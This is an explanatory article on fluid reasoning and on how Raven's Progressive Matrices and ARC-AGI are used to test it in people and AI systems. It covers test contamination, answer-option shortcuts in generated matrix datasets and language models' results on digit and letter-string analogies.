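# Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI as tests of fluid reasoning in AI systems

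## What is fluid reasoning, and why test machines for it?

Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems by working out relations and rules rather than recalling what one has learned. Psychologists also call it fluid intelligence and contrast it with crystallised knowledge, which is learned facts, words and procedures, and the ability to apply them. AI researchers have borrowed the distinction to describe what language models can and cannot do. Two of the tests they use are Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles that a psychologist designed for people in 1938, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that AI researchers have been designing for machines since 2019.

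### Two routes to one answer

People use fluid reasoning when they work out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching which cards win. Converting a recipe from ounces to grams by a method learned at school draws on crystallised knowledge instead. Most real tasks use both.

John Horn, who helped develop the theory of fluid and crystallised intelligence, described a puzzle that can be solved with either. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot, and the other half wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who knows algebra can let x stand for the number of one-legged patients, who wear x shoes. Half of the other 100 − x patients wear two shoes each, which adds 100 − x shoes, so the total is x + (100 − x) = 100. Horn counted this as the crystallised route, because algebra is taught by a culture.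 He then imagined a boy too young for algebra who sees that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, since half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also wear one shoe each, so the boy concludes that 100 patients wear 100 shoes.

Both children write down "100", and so would a third who had heard the puzzle last week and remembered the answer. An examiner who sees only the answer sheet cannot tell the three apart, and the same problem causes much of the difficulty in testing machines for fluid reasoning.

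Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943, and Horn, his former student, extended it from the 1960s. Part of the idea came from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the correspondence of the time and found that Cattell had taken over Hebb's two types of intelligence, A and B, and renamed them. Hebb had been testing brain-surgery patients in Montreal. One of them, KM, lost a large amount of frontal-lobe tissue but scored almost the same on the standard tests (*Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*). Hebb concluded that either the missing tissue had contributed little to mental ability or the tests were too insensitive to detect the loss, so doubt about what intelligence tests measure was part of the theory's background from the beginning.

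Fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge age differently, which is one reason to distinguish them. In Cattell's account, which *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* summarises, fluid reasoning grows until young adulthood, levels off and then declines. Crystallised knowledge can keep growing well into adulthood and falls only slowly towards the end of life. But the two are related. According to Cattell's "investment theory", people build up knowledge by applying their fluid reasoning to whatever interests them. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, infers that traces of fluid reasoning remain in crystallised knowledge.

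### The general factor

People who score above average on one test of mental ability will probably score above average on others too, whether the tests cover vocabulary, arithmetic or picturing a shape from another side. *Binet's Error* treats this as the central finding of intelligence testing. Charles Spearman, who described this pattern in 1904, called whatever the tests have in common *g*, or general intelligence.

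Scores on different tests overlap moderately. Stankov cites an average correlation between tests of 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. With correlations of that size, a single common factor, *g*, accounts for about 35% of the differences in people's scores. The share drops to about 24% in studies that also include tasks of hearing, touch and the other senses, which suggests that the size of *g* depends partly on which tests researchers include.

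The founders of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the usual model today, disagreed about how fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge relate to *g*. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* describes the model as a hierarchy with *g* at the top and eight to ten broad abilities beneath it, including fluid and crystallised ability. But Stankov reports that only John Carroll wanted *g* at the top. Horn rejected it, and Cattell broadly sided with Horn. They preferred a set of correlated broad abilities with nothing above them. Stankov himself keeps a *g* but thinks it is "close to being negligible".

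This reflects an older dispute about whether *g* exists or is only a product of the statistics. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* cautions that a factor of this kind summarizes how people rank across many tests and need not correspond to any process in their heads. The caution matters more when the test-taker is a machine, because Spearman's finding is about people and doesn't justify assuming that a program that does well on one reasoning test will do well on another.

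### Why recall is a problem with language models

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. That text includes textbooks, exam papers with their answers, and people's discussions of both. When the model answers an exam question correctly, it may have worked the answer out, or the answer may have been in the training text. Often the truth is probably somewhere in between, and the text included a question of the same form with different numbers.

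A test is contaminated when its items, or many very similar ones, appear in a model's training data, much as a school exam is compromised when the paper leaks. The model's score may still be good evidence of crystallised knowledge, but it is poor evidence of fluid reasoning. Testing fluid reasoning requires problems the model cannot have seen before.

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as tests of crystallised intelligence, and Raven's and ARC-AGI as tests of fluid intelligence. Yang and colleagues warn that any fixed set of puzzles, including those that test fluid intelligence, is prone to contamination, so they wrote programs that generate puzzles instead. For a rule such as "move the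 shape to the right", one program generates many grids, with the distance set anywhere from 1 to 30 cells, and a second program computes the correct answer to each. A model that had memorised a few instances should do well on those and worse on the others, so Yang and colleagues measure how consistent its accuracy is across the variants as well as how high it is.

The sorting is imprecise, because a hard competition problem takes several steps of reasoning as well as knowledge. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 2026. If the report is correct, the proof was new and could not have been recalled from memory. But the work also drew on a great deal of learned mathematics, so it cannot show how well the reasoning would work without that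 knowledge. To test reasoning separately from knowledge, a tester needs problems that are new and require hardly any knowledge.

### Raven's and ARC

John C. Raven, a British psychologist, published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. Each item is a grid of figures, usually three by three, with the last one missing, and the test taker picks the missing figure from several options. In a very easy item, the top row might show one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The answer is three triangles, and finding it requires no reading and almost no schooling. Raven's became one of the most common measures of fluid reasoning, so common that Stankov complains of research that uses it as the only measure of general intelligence. Cattell published a "culture fair" test in 1949 that was also meant to avoid the influence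 of upbringing, but later scholars have concluded that this is hard to do.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), in 2019. He built it for machines, to measure how efficiently they pick up new skills, whatever skills they already have. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, an input and an output, with one rule connecting them all. The solver has to find the rule and draw the output for a new input, and gets credit only if every cell is correct. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the design to Raven's and to the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge priors, which are basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry that seem to be present early in human life.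 ARC-AGI is meant to require no other prior knowledge. A harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing.

ARC-AGI's organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden, which protects against exact copies in the training data but not against practice on similar puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach a score of 24%. After that much practice, a hidden puzzle is new to a system only to some degree.

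Another question is whether either test measures fluid reasoning. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A mathematics exam in tiny print, for example, partly measures eyesight. Real failures can be harder to spot. Researchers have long used three quick laboratory exercises, the flanker, Simon and spatial Stroop tasks, to measure how well people suppress distracting information. In the flanker task, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. If all three tasks measured the same ability well, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* argues that the scores agree too weakly for the tasks to be reasonable measures of the same ability.

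A test can overstate or understate a machine's reasoning ability. A model may score high because its training data contained thousands of similar puzzles. Even if it has grasped the rule, it may score low because it misreads the picture or loses track of what it did ten moves ago.

### From failure to near-perfect scores

Vahdati and colleagues report that the best AI results on the original ARC puzzles were below 20% until 2024. An average online worker could solve 77% of a public set of them. Most language models of that period answered without extended reasoning beforehand. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, groups such systems as base language models on its *Leaderboard*. (Engineers also use "base model" for a network before any fine-tuning.) A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It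 can propose a rule, find that the rule fails on the second example, and try another.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and ARC Prize (2025) considered them as significant as the invention of language models. On another set of puzzles, generated by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without extended reasoning, by over 20% on average.

By December 2026 the best systems scored at or near the top of the scale on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Vahdati and colleagues had recorded 96% on ARC-AGI-1, and Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reported 87% on ARC-AGI-2 from an openly available model running offline on limited hardware. Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's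 Opus 4.7, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) later reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

That last figure depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in a plainer harness, the model scored at best 62.7%. The plainer harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote, while the other also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. This difference in memory accounted for some 37 points. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call it artificial general intelligence.

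This record may show that models lacked fluid reasoning and then acquired it. Alternatively, the early models may have reasoned better than their scores suggested, with weak visual perception or limited memory lowering their results, or the later models may have trained on so many similar puzzles that the tests no longer count as new to them.

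## What does a Raven's matrix ask for, and what does it measure in people?

People, too, may do well on Raven's partly because they are used to such puzzles. Psychologists have almost ninety years of results they can check for this effect, and they have closely studied how people work out their answers.

### The three forms and their norms

The Standard Progressive Matrices, the original form, has 60 items in five sets of 12, and the items get harder within each set. The Coloured form has 36 easier items, most of them on coloured backgrounds, for young children, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. The Advanced form, for adolescents and adults of above-average ability, has 12 items in Set I, which examiners often use as practice, and 36 in Set II. Each item has six to eight answer options. Set II items always have eight, so blind guessing would earn four or five points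 out of 36.

*The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2000), by the designer's son, John Raven, describes the tests as untimed because they are meant to find out how hard a problem a person can solve. Examiners often set a time limit anyway. The standard limit for the Advanced form is 40 minutes, and the British armed forces gave recruits a 20-minute version of the Standard form from 1942. Under a time limit, some of the errors on the last items are counted against people who never reached them.

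The raw score is the number of correct answers. An examiner uses a table of norms, which lists the scores of a large sample of people by age, to convert it to a percentile, the percentage of people the same age who score lower. In the British norms of 1979, 38 correct answers on the Standard form put a child of eight at the 90th percentile, a child of ten at the 50th, and a child of twelve and a half at the 25th. The younger Raven objects to converting these percentiles into IQs. The IQ scale assumes that scores form a bell curve, but within a single age group, scores on the test often don't, and some of the distributions have two peaks.

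### A worked example

Here is a matrix of medium difficulty, described in words.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one white circle | two white squares | three white triangles |
| Row 2 | one grey square | two grey triangles | three grey circles |
| Row 3 | one black triangle | two black circles | ? |

The first pattern is the number of figures, which goes one, two, three across both the top and middle rows. The bottom row begins one, two, so the missing cell should hold three figures.

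Colour doesn't change within a row. The top row is all white and the middle row all grey. Both visible cells in the bottom row are black, so the three figures should be black.

Shape is a little harder to work out, because it changes at every step and no shape stays in one column. But the first two rows each use circles, squares and triangles once. The bottom row already has a triangle and circles, which leaves squares. The answer is three black squares, which also fits the third column, where there are triangles and circles but no squares yet.

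Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, found that five types of rule cover almost every problem in the Advanced form. The matrix above uses three of them. Colour follows a "constant in a row" rule, number follows a "quantitative pairwise progression", and shape follows a "distribution of three values".

The fourth type is figure addition or subtraction, in which two cells combine to make the third, as when a vertical line and a horizontal line make a cross. The fifth and most abstract is the "distribution of two values". Each figure appears in two of the row's three cells, and the solver has to treat its absence from the other as part of the pattern. A row might contain a circle and a star, then a star and a cross, then a circle and a cross.

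### What makes a matrix hard

Carpenter and colleagues gave 34 of the problems to 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked their eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The best student made two errors and the worst made 20. All of them compared neighbouring cells and found one rule at a time. On problems with two rules, students took about 10 seconds to state the first and another 10 to state the second. With three rules, the gap between statements grew to about 24 seconds. They scanned along a row or column 7 times on problems with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three.

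Errors also rose with the number of rules. Students got 6% of the problems wrong when the only rule was a progression, 17% when it was an addition or subtraction, and 29% when it was a distribution of three values. On problems with three or four rules, they got an average of 59% wrong. The number of rules, excluding constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in difficulty between problems.

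Some problems are hard because it's unclear which figures belong together. In one, the cells contain rectangles, curves and straight lines, but the rules apply to whatever is horizontal and whatever is vertical, regardless of shape. Most people would first look for a rule for the rectangles, then have to abandon that grouping and start again. In problems with such misleading cues, 74% of the errors came from students who had grouped the figures wrongly or found no grouping at all.

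Carpenter and colleagues turned their account into two computer programs to test whether it was complete enough to solve real items. Both programs work from written descriptions of the figures, not pictures. The first, FAIRAVEN, compares neighbouring cells, matches the differences to a rule on its list, and repeats this until it has accounted for everything in the row. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same number as the median student. It lacks the distribution-of-two-values rule and can't back up after a wrong grouping. It also processes several rules at once, which becomes unmanageable when there are three or four.

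BETTERAVEN, the second program, has an extra component that keeps track of goals, works on one rule at a time and backtracks when a grouping fails. It also has the fifth rule and can match a figure with the absence of one. It solved 32 problems, about as many as the best student.

Carpenter and colleagues then disabled parts of BETTERAVEN to find the source of its advantage. Without the distribution-of-two-values rule, it solved nine fewer problems, bringing it down to FAIRAVEN's level. They also built versions in which additional rules crowded out goals. A version that could handle only three rules before this happened solved 11 fewer problems, and one that could handle five solved four fewer. They concluded that students differ mainly in how abstract a relation they can find and in how many goals they can manage in working memory, the limited store for information a person is using.

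A separate experiment supports the claim about goals. Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Because the students already knew the strategy, the main difficulty was keeping track of nested goals, such as moving one disc so that another could move. Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's, which is close to the correlation between two sittings of Raven's. Among the 34 higher-scoring students, the correlation was 0.57. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle also takes some abstraction, so the correlation can't all be due to memory for goals.

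Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, doubt that working memory explains the differences between people. They point out that the two programs differ only in their instructions, which are a kind of knowledge. They also cite a finding that the problems that put the most load on working memory don't correlate best with separate tests of working memory, though they should if the memory account were right.

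The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The nine problems that BETTERAVEN couldn't solve without one of its rules seem to favour Fox and Mitchum's explanation, but each problem also contained several rules, so they were demanding in both respects.

Both programs started with a list of rules and only had to recognise which ones applied. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little for comparing students, since every student correctly described each of the first four types of rule on some problem. The head start matters more for interpreting a score, because BETTERAVEN matched the best student in the group without having to discover any of the rule types.

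### Constructing and eliminating

Both programs work out what the missing cell should contain and then look for it among the options. The higher-scoring students did this too. Lower-scoring students sometimes looked through the options before finding the rules, particularly on hard problems, and tried to eliminate some. Other researchers have found the same difference between high and low scorers on geometric analogies.

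How much reasoning a person needs to solve an item by elimination depends on the wrong options. If only one option in the worked example showed three black figures, someone who had noticed number and colour could choose it without thinking about shape. If the options also included three black circles and three black triangles, the same person would have to guess among three. Raven's includes wrong options that satisfy some of the rules but not others, which limits this shortcut but doesn't remove it. A person can solve a few of the first items in Set I of the Advanced form without finding a rule, by continuing the lines into the gap.

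Even people who construct the answer may describe the pattern differently. If a row shows arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, one person may see a set of three directions, and another may see a transformation, with the arrow turning by a third of a circle each time. Both descriptions lead to the right answer, so a count of correct answers doesn't show which one a person used. On problems where students differed in this way, those who described a transformation were wrong 31% of the time, compared with 53% for those who described a set. The highest scorers preferred transformations by 3.6 to 1, while the lowest scorers used the two equally often.

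### How closely does the score track fluid reasoning?

The main evidence that Raven's measures fluid reasoning is that its scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, including ones that look nothing like it. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a map, based on the scores of 241 high-school students, that places strongly correlated tests close together. Raven's is near the centre, close to a test in which people continue a series of letters. Simpler tests lie towards the edge, in separate clusters for words, numbers and spatial tasks. If Raven's mainly measured skill with shapes, it should have been among the spatial tests.

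According to the younger Raven, scores on the matrices correlate at about 0.5 with scores on vocabulary, a standard measure of crystallised knowledge, among people of the same age. The two tests therefore share about a quarter of their variation. Raven's also depends less on social background than vocabulary does, though it is not independent of upbringing. In the British sample of 1979, the father's social class accounted for about 9% of the differences between children of the same age on Raven's and 16% on vocabulary.

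Some psychologists have gone further and treated Raven's as a pure measure of *g*, the general factor. Gilles Gignac rejected this in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015). He argued that a pure measure would need a remarkably high correlation with *g*. Once *g* was accounted for, Raven's should share nothing with any narrower group of tests, such as other tests of fluid reasoning. Almost none of the score should reflect abilities specific to Raven's, such as a knack for spotting patterns in grids.

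Gignac found very mixed results on these points in earlier studies. His last condition matters most for the question of familiarity, because any skill that helps with matrices and little else would count as specific to the test. Raven's can still be a good measure of reasoning without meeting all three conditions.

### Why have scores risen?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts the rise at about 3 IQ points a decade in the United States and 7 or 8 in some other countries. *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide* (Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris, 2019) assembled Raven's data from 744 samples, covering all three forms of the test and the years 1950 to 2014.

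The increases on Raven's were among the largest. In the British norms for Set II of the Advanced form, the median score at age 20 rose from 9 out of 36 in 1962 to 22 in 1992. A score of 22 was above the 90th percentile in 1962. Adults' vocabulary scores changed much less between the 1940s and 1992. We would expect the opposite if Raven's measured a fixed capacity and vocabulary tests measured culture.

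The rise in scores also makes it harder to tell how much fluid reasoning declines with age. When psychologists test people of all ages in the same year, older people do worse on Raven's, which looks like the decline that Cattell described. But the younger Raven found similar scores in two samples of people born in 1922, one tested at about 20 and the other at 70. Much of the apparent decline may come from comparing people born in different decades.

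Raven doubts that familiarity explains the rise, because scores on verbal reasoning tests also rose, which icons and computer games would not explain. On another intelligence test, the Stanford–Binet, the largest gains were among children who had not yet started school. He suspects the cause is better nutrition, welfare and hygiene, since height and birth weight rose over the same period, though he considers the evidence uncertain. Fox and Mitchum reply that food supplements have only small effects on test scores, and that the times and places where nutrition improved don't closely match those where scores rose.

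Their own explanation is that modern life has taught people to approach problems by looking for another relation when the obvious one fails, and by leaving open what a figure stands for. If so, the gains should be largest on items where figures that play the same role look different and appear in different places. In a distribution-of-two-values problem, for instance, a pair of stars in one row may correspond to a pair of crosses in the next, though all they have in common is that each is a pair.

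Fox and Mitchum tested this with the results of 2,256 young British adults born around 1940 and 1,611 students born around 1990. The two groups had almost the same overall success rate on the Advanced form, 60% and 63%, but they succeeded on different items. The more dissimilar the matching figures in an item, the more the later group gained over the earlier one (correlation 0.60). Items with more rules were harder for both groups, but the number of rules had almost no relation to the gains (−0.10), whereas a general improvement in working memory should have helped most on the items with many rules.

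The comparison isn't clean, because the earlier group were air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers, while the later group were students from several countries. But the pattern also appeared when Fox and Mitchum compared each of the five later samples separately with the earlier group.

In a second study, they looked at the wrong answers of 223 people in two groups, with average ages of 19 and 73. A wrong answer that fits two of three rules shows more understanding than one that fits none, though both score zero. Among people with the same total score, the older ones tended to find more of the rules. The effect was modest, and age is hard to separate from generation here, but the result suggests that the same score can come from different strengths.

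This weakens one of the better arguments that Raven's measures the same thing in everyone. The younger Raven showed that items fall into nearly the same order of difficulty for children from eight social classes, and inferred that the test can't be foreign to the way any of those groups think. In Fox and Mitchum's second study, the right and wrong answers of both generations also fitted a single scale of difficulty well. Differences between the generations appeared only when Fox and Mitchum examined which wrong options people had chosen.

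The rise is also probably not simply a rise in *g*. *To g or Not to g?* analyzed 1,187 children's results on a different family of tests, the Wechsler scales, and found that scores did not consistently rise most on the subtests most closely related to *g*.

Familiarity can also matter within a single generation. Fox and Mitchum describe an experiment by Meo, Roberts and Marucci (2007), who rebuilt Raven's problems with the same relations but different figures. People found the problems easiest when the figures were ordinary letters, harder when they were invented symbols that looked like letters, and hardest in the original version. Since the relations were the same, the differences must have come from how easily people recognised and matched the figures.

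Knowledge of the actual items is a simpler problem. By 1998 the classic items had become so well known that the test's publishers brought out parallel versions of the Standard and Coloured forms, with new items matched to the old ones in difficulty. But new items, like ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles, still favour people who have practised on similar ones. Someone who has practised on matrices expects each one to combine several rules and knows what those rules tend to be. Even in people, then, a Raven's score partly reflects familiarity with this kind of problem. It is most informative when the people being compared have had about the same exposure to such problems, which is hard to arrange for a language model.

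## How have machines done on Raven-type matrices?

Carpenter and colleagues' 1990 programs solved Raven's own items, but they started with a list of rules. From 2018, AI researchers tried neural networks, which have to learn any rules themselves. These programs learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until their answers are right. They need far more examples than the 60 items of the Standard form, so researchers wrote software to generate new matrices. The best-known scores for neural networks, and for language models that read matrices as text, come from such imitations rather than Raven's copyrighted items.

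### Networks trained on generated matrices

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated a set of matrices called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million for training and 200,000 for testing. Each matrix follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, the rule "progression, shape, colour" makes the shapes' grey get steadily darker or lighter. The generator can use 29 such combinations. It also adds irrelevant variation, such as lines that change at random when the rules concern only shapes.

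Blind guessing among the eight options would score 12.5%. ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, scored 42.0%. Barrett and colleagues' own design, the Wild Relation Network, scored 62.6%, and 78.3% on matrices without irrelevant variation. For each option, the network fills the gap with it, compares every pair of the nine panels, and turns the comparisons into a score. It then picks the option with the highest score.

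These test matrices were new, but they followed rules that the network had practised. Barrett and colleagues then retrained the network, each time holding something back for the test. In one version, the training matrices had rules about the colour of lines and about other attributes of shapes, but never about the colour of shapes. Every test matrix had a rule about the colour of shapes.

| What was new in the test | Accuracy on matrices of the practised kind | Accuracy on the test |
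|---|---|---|
| Only the individual matrices | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes and shades in between the practised ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Two practised rules that had never appeared together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Rules on two attributes that had never appeared together | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| A new combination of relation, object and attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Sizes and shades beyond the practised range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
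| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the last four results are close to what guessing would score. The network had learned to use relations on the colour of lines, but this did not help it with the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues expected that almost anyone who could use a relation on line colour could also use it on shape colour, though they ran no formal study of people. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests scored above 80%, while newcomers often did much less well.

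Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed partly because it had not detected sizes and shades outside its training range. They also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each matrix as well as solve it. Accuracy rose to 76.9% on the ordinary test and to 56.3% on new pairs of rules it had trained on, but stayed near chance, at 15.5%, on sizes and shades outside the training range.

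Two years later, *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) raised the best PGM score from 62.6% to 98.0%. Both scores are for practised rules, the first row of the table. Even a near-perfect score is weak evidence of fluid reasoning here, because the model had practised so much on matrices of the same kind.

### How a network could answer without the matrix

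Zhang and colleagues released a second collection, RAVEN, in 2019. It has 70,000 questions in seven layouts. Its rules apply only along the rows and govern the number, position, type, size and colour of the figures. A network called CoPINet soon scored 91.4% on it. *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a network could reach a similar score without using the matrix.

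The fault was in how the generator made the wrong options. It took the correct answer and changed one attribute at random, and it did this seven times. Suppose the answer is three black squares, as in the matrix from the previous section. The wrong options might then be:

- two black squares and four black squares, with the number changed;
- three white squares and three grey squares, with the colour changed;
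- three black circles, three black triangles and three black stars, with the shape changed.

Six of the eight options contain three figures, six have black figures, and five show squares. Someone who had never seen the matrix could arrive at three black squares by choosing the most common number, colour and shape.

Hu and colleagues trained networks on the options alone to see whether they could find the answer without the matrix. CoPINet scored 94.2%, slightly more than with the matrix. A ResNet scored 71.9% without the matrix and 53.4% with it, so the matrix seems to have been mainly a distraction. PGM has a milder version of the problem. In Barrett and colleagues' own check, a network given only the options scored 22.4%, about ten points above chance.

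Hu and colleagues repaired RAVEN by keeping the matrices and replacing the answer options. Their procedure starts from the correct answer and picks three attributes, with one alternative value for each. It adds a copy of the answer with the first attribute changed, making two options. It then copies both with the second attribute changed, making four, and copies all four with the third changed, making eight. In the example, the options would be every combination of three or two figures, black or grey, squares or circles. Each of these values appears in exactly four options, so counting them no longer reveals the answer.

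On the repaired set, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, the two networks that weren't shown the matrix fell to 14.2% and 12.2%, about chance. CoPINet, which was shown the matrix, fell from 91.4% to 46.1%. Hu and colleagues' own network, which scores each option separately and so can't compare them, got 60.7% on RAVEN and 60.8% on I-RAVEN. About half of CoPINet's original score therefore did not come from finding rules. Benny and colleagues produced another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR. Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, describe it as requiring a solver to judge the wrong options against the matrix as well.

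Networks still had difficulty with unfamiliar rules after the repair. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) removed every matrix with a progression from the I-RAVEN training set, then tested networks on progressions. The best network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models, trained from scratch on written descriptions of the figures. It scored 92.6% on practised rules and 47.0% on the missing one. When Li also removed arithmetic rules, its score on the missing rules fell to 31.5%. Two networks that worked from pictures did worse on missing rules, scoring 30.3% and 36.4% with one rule omitted and 16.1% and 23.9% with two.

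Li attributes the drop to memorisation, but the transformer may have applied the rules it knew and guessed at the rest. The options differ in three attributes with two values each, so a solver that gets two attributes right and guesses the third will score 50%, close to the transformer's 47%. Still, the first two rows show the new rule in full, and the test consists of working it out from them, which the transformer apparently didn't do.

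### Turning a matrix into text

General language models are a different case, because their developers did not set out to train them on matrices. Early ones could not take pictures as input, so researchers translated the matrices into text. Here is the black-squares matrix in digits.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 4 7 | 2 4 8 | 3 4 9 |
| Row 2 | 1 5 8 | 2 5 9 | 3 5 7 |
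| Row 3 | 1 6 9 | 2 6 7 | ? |

The first digit in each cell is the number of figures. The second is the colour, with 4 for white, 5 for grey and 6 for black. The third is the shape, with 7 for a circle, 8 for a square and 9 for a triangle. The answer is 3 6 8, or three black squares, and a reader can find it without knowing what the digits stand for.

Translating the matrix into digits keeps the rules but does some of the solver's work. Somebody looking at the picture has to separate the figures, count them, and notice that number, colour and shape matter while size and position don't. The digit version includes only the relevant attributes and gives each a fixed place in the cell, so the solver knows what to compare with what. Working that out was the main source of error in Raven's problems with misleading cues. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) accordingly says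 only that the digit format arguably keeps the demands of the original.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a set of such problems, the Digit Matrices, and gave them to a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to respond well to prompts. Of the 32 problem types, 22 used one to three rules (constant, progression or distribution-of-three), each governing its own digit. The other ten were logic problems, in which the digits in one cell depend on which digits appear in two others. For example, in the row "1", "3", "1 3", the last cell contains every digit from the first two.

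Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, solved one problem of each type after reading instructions and seeing one easy example. GPT-3 got no instructions or examples, only the matrix up to the opening bracket of the missing last cell. Whatever it wrote before the closing bracket counted as its answer. The students and GPT-3 first produced their own answer and then, as a second measure, chose from eight options.

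GPT-3 scored above the students' average on all the main types of problem. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' when it had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times when it chose from a set of options. Some students scored higher than GPT-3, and the best got every problem right.

Webb and colleagues also found that GPT-3 and the students both did worse on progressions, on problems with more different rules, and on logic problems where matching digits were not lined up in the same position in each cell. They read this as a sign of a human-like process, but the effects differed greatly in size. Having the matching digits out of line multiplied the students' odds of a correct answer by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. For a solver who gets 80% of the lined-up problems right, those ratios would mean about 68% and 19% on the others. GPT-3 did much less well when it had to work out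 which digits belonged together than when the layout showed this.

### Are digit matrices as hard as Raven's?

Webb and colleagues argued that their problems call on much the same reasoning as Raven's. To support this, they compared their students with 80 people who had taken Raven's Standard items in an earlier study. The two groups made errors at similar rates on one-rule, two-rule and logic problems. No other part of the study involves Raven's own items, and only people took them.

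*Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected the comparison in 2023. Mitchell argued that people find the two versions equally hard because they are so good at picking out figures and their attributes that this step takes almost no effort. It may be the hardest step for a machine, so one version could be much harder for machines than the other.

Mitchell's argument seems right, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged much of it, noting that the objects and attributes are already separated in the text. The GPT-3 result therefore concerns only the ability to find rules after that separation has been done. Testing whether a model can do the separation itself requires pictures.

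### Had GPT-3 seen such problems before?

Hodel and West objected more generally that Webb and colleagues had not shown that GPT-3 can solve new problems, because they had not ruled out that the problems or variants of them were in its training data. Hodel and West also doubted that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a language model. They rejected the comparison with students as evidence either way, pointing out that adults would beat children on these problems and nobody would conclude that children can't reason.

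Hodel and West used another of Webb and colleagues' tests, letter strings. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", for example, most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order at the top of each problem, and made some changes skip a letter. The accuracy of 121 students stayed high, but GPT-3's fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of problem. GPT-3's accuracy held up on the other two, which only required deleting or rearranging letters already in the problem.

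In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found a similar weakness in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest letter-string problems, averaged over ordinary alphabets, shuffled ones and invented ones made of symbols, people got 75% right and the best model got 49%. The models were usually correct when asked directly which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 always was. People also did badly on harder letter-string problems, and the gap narrowed.

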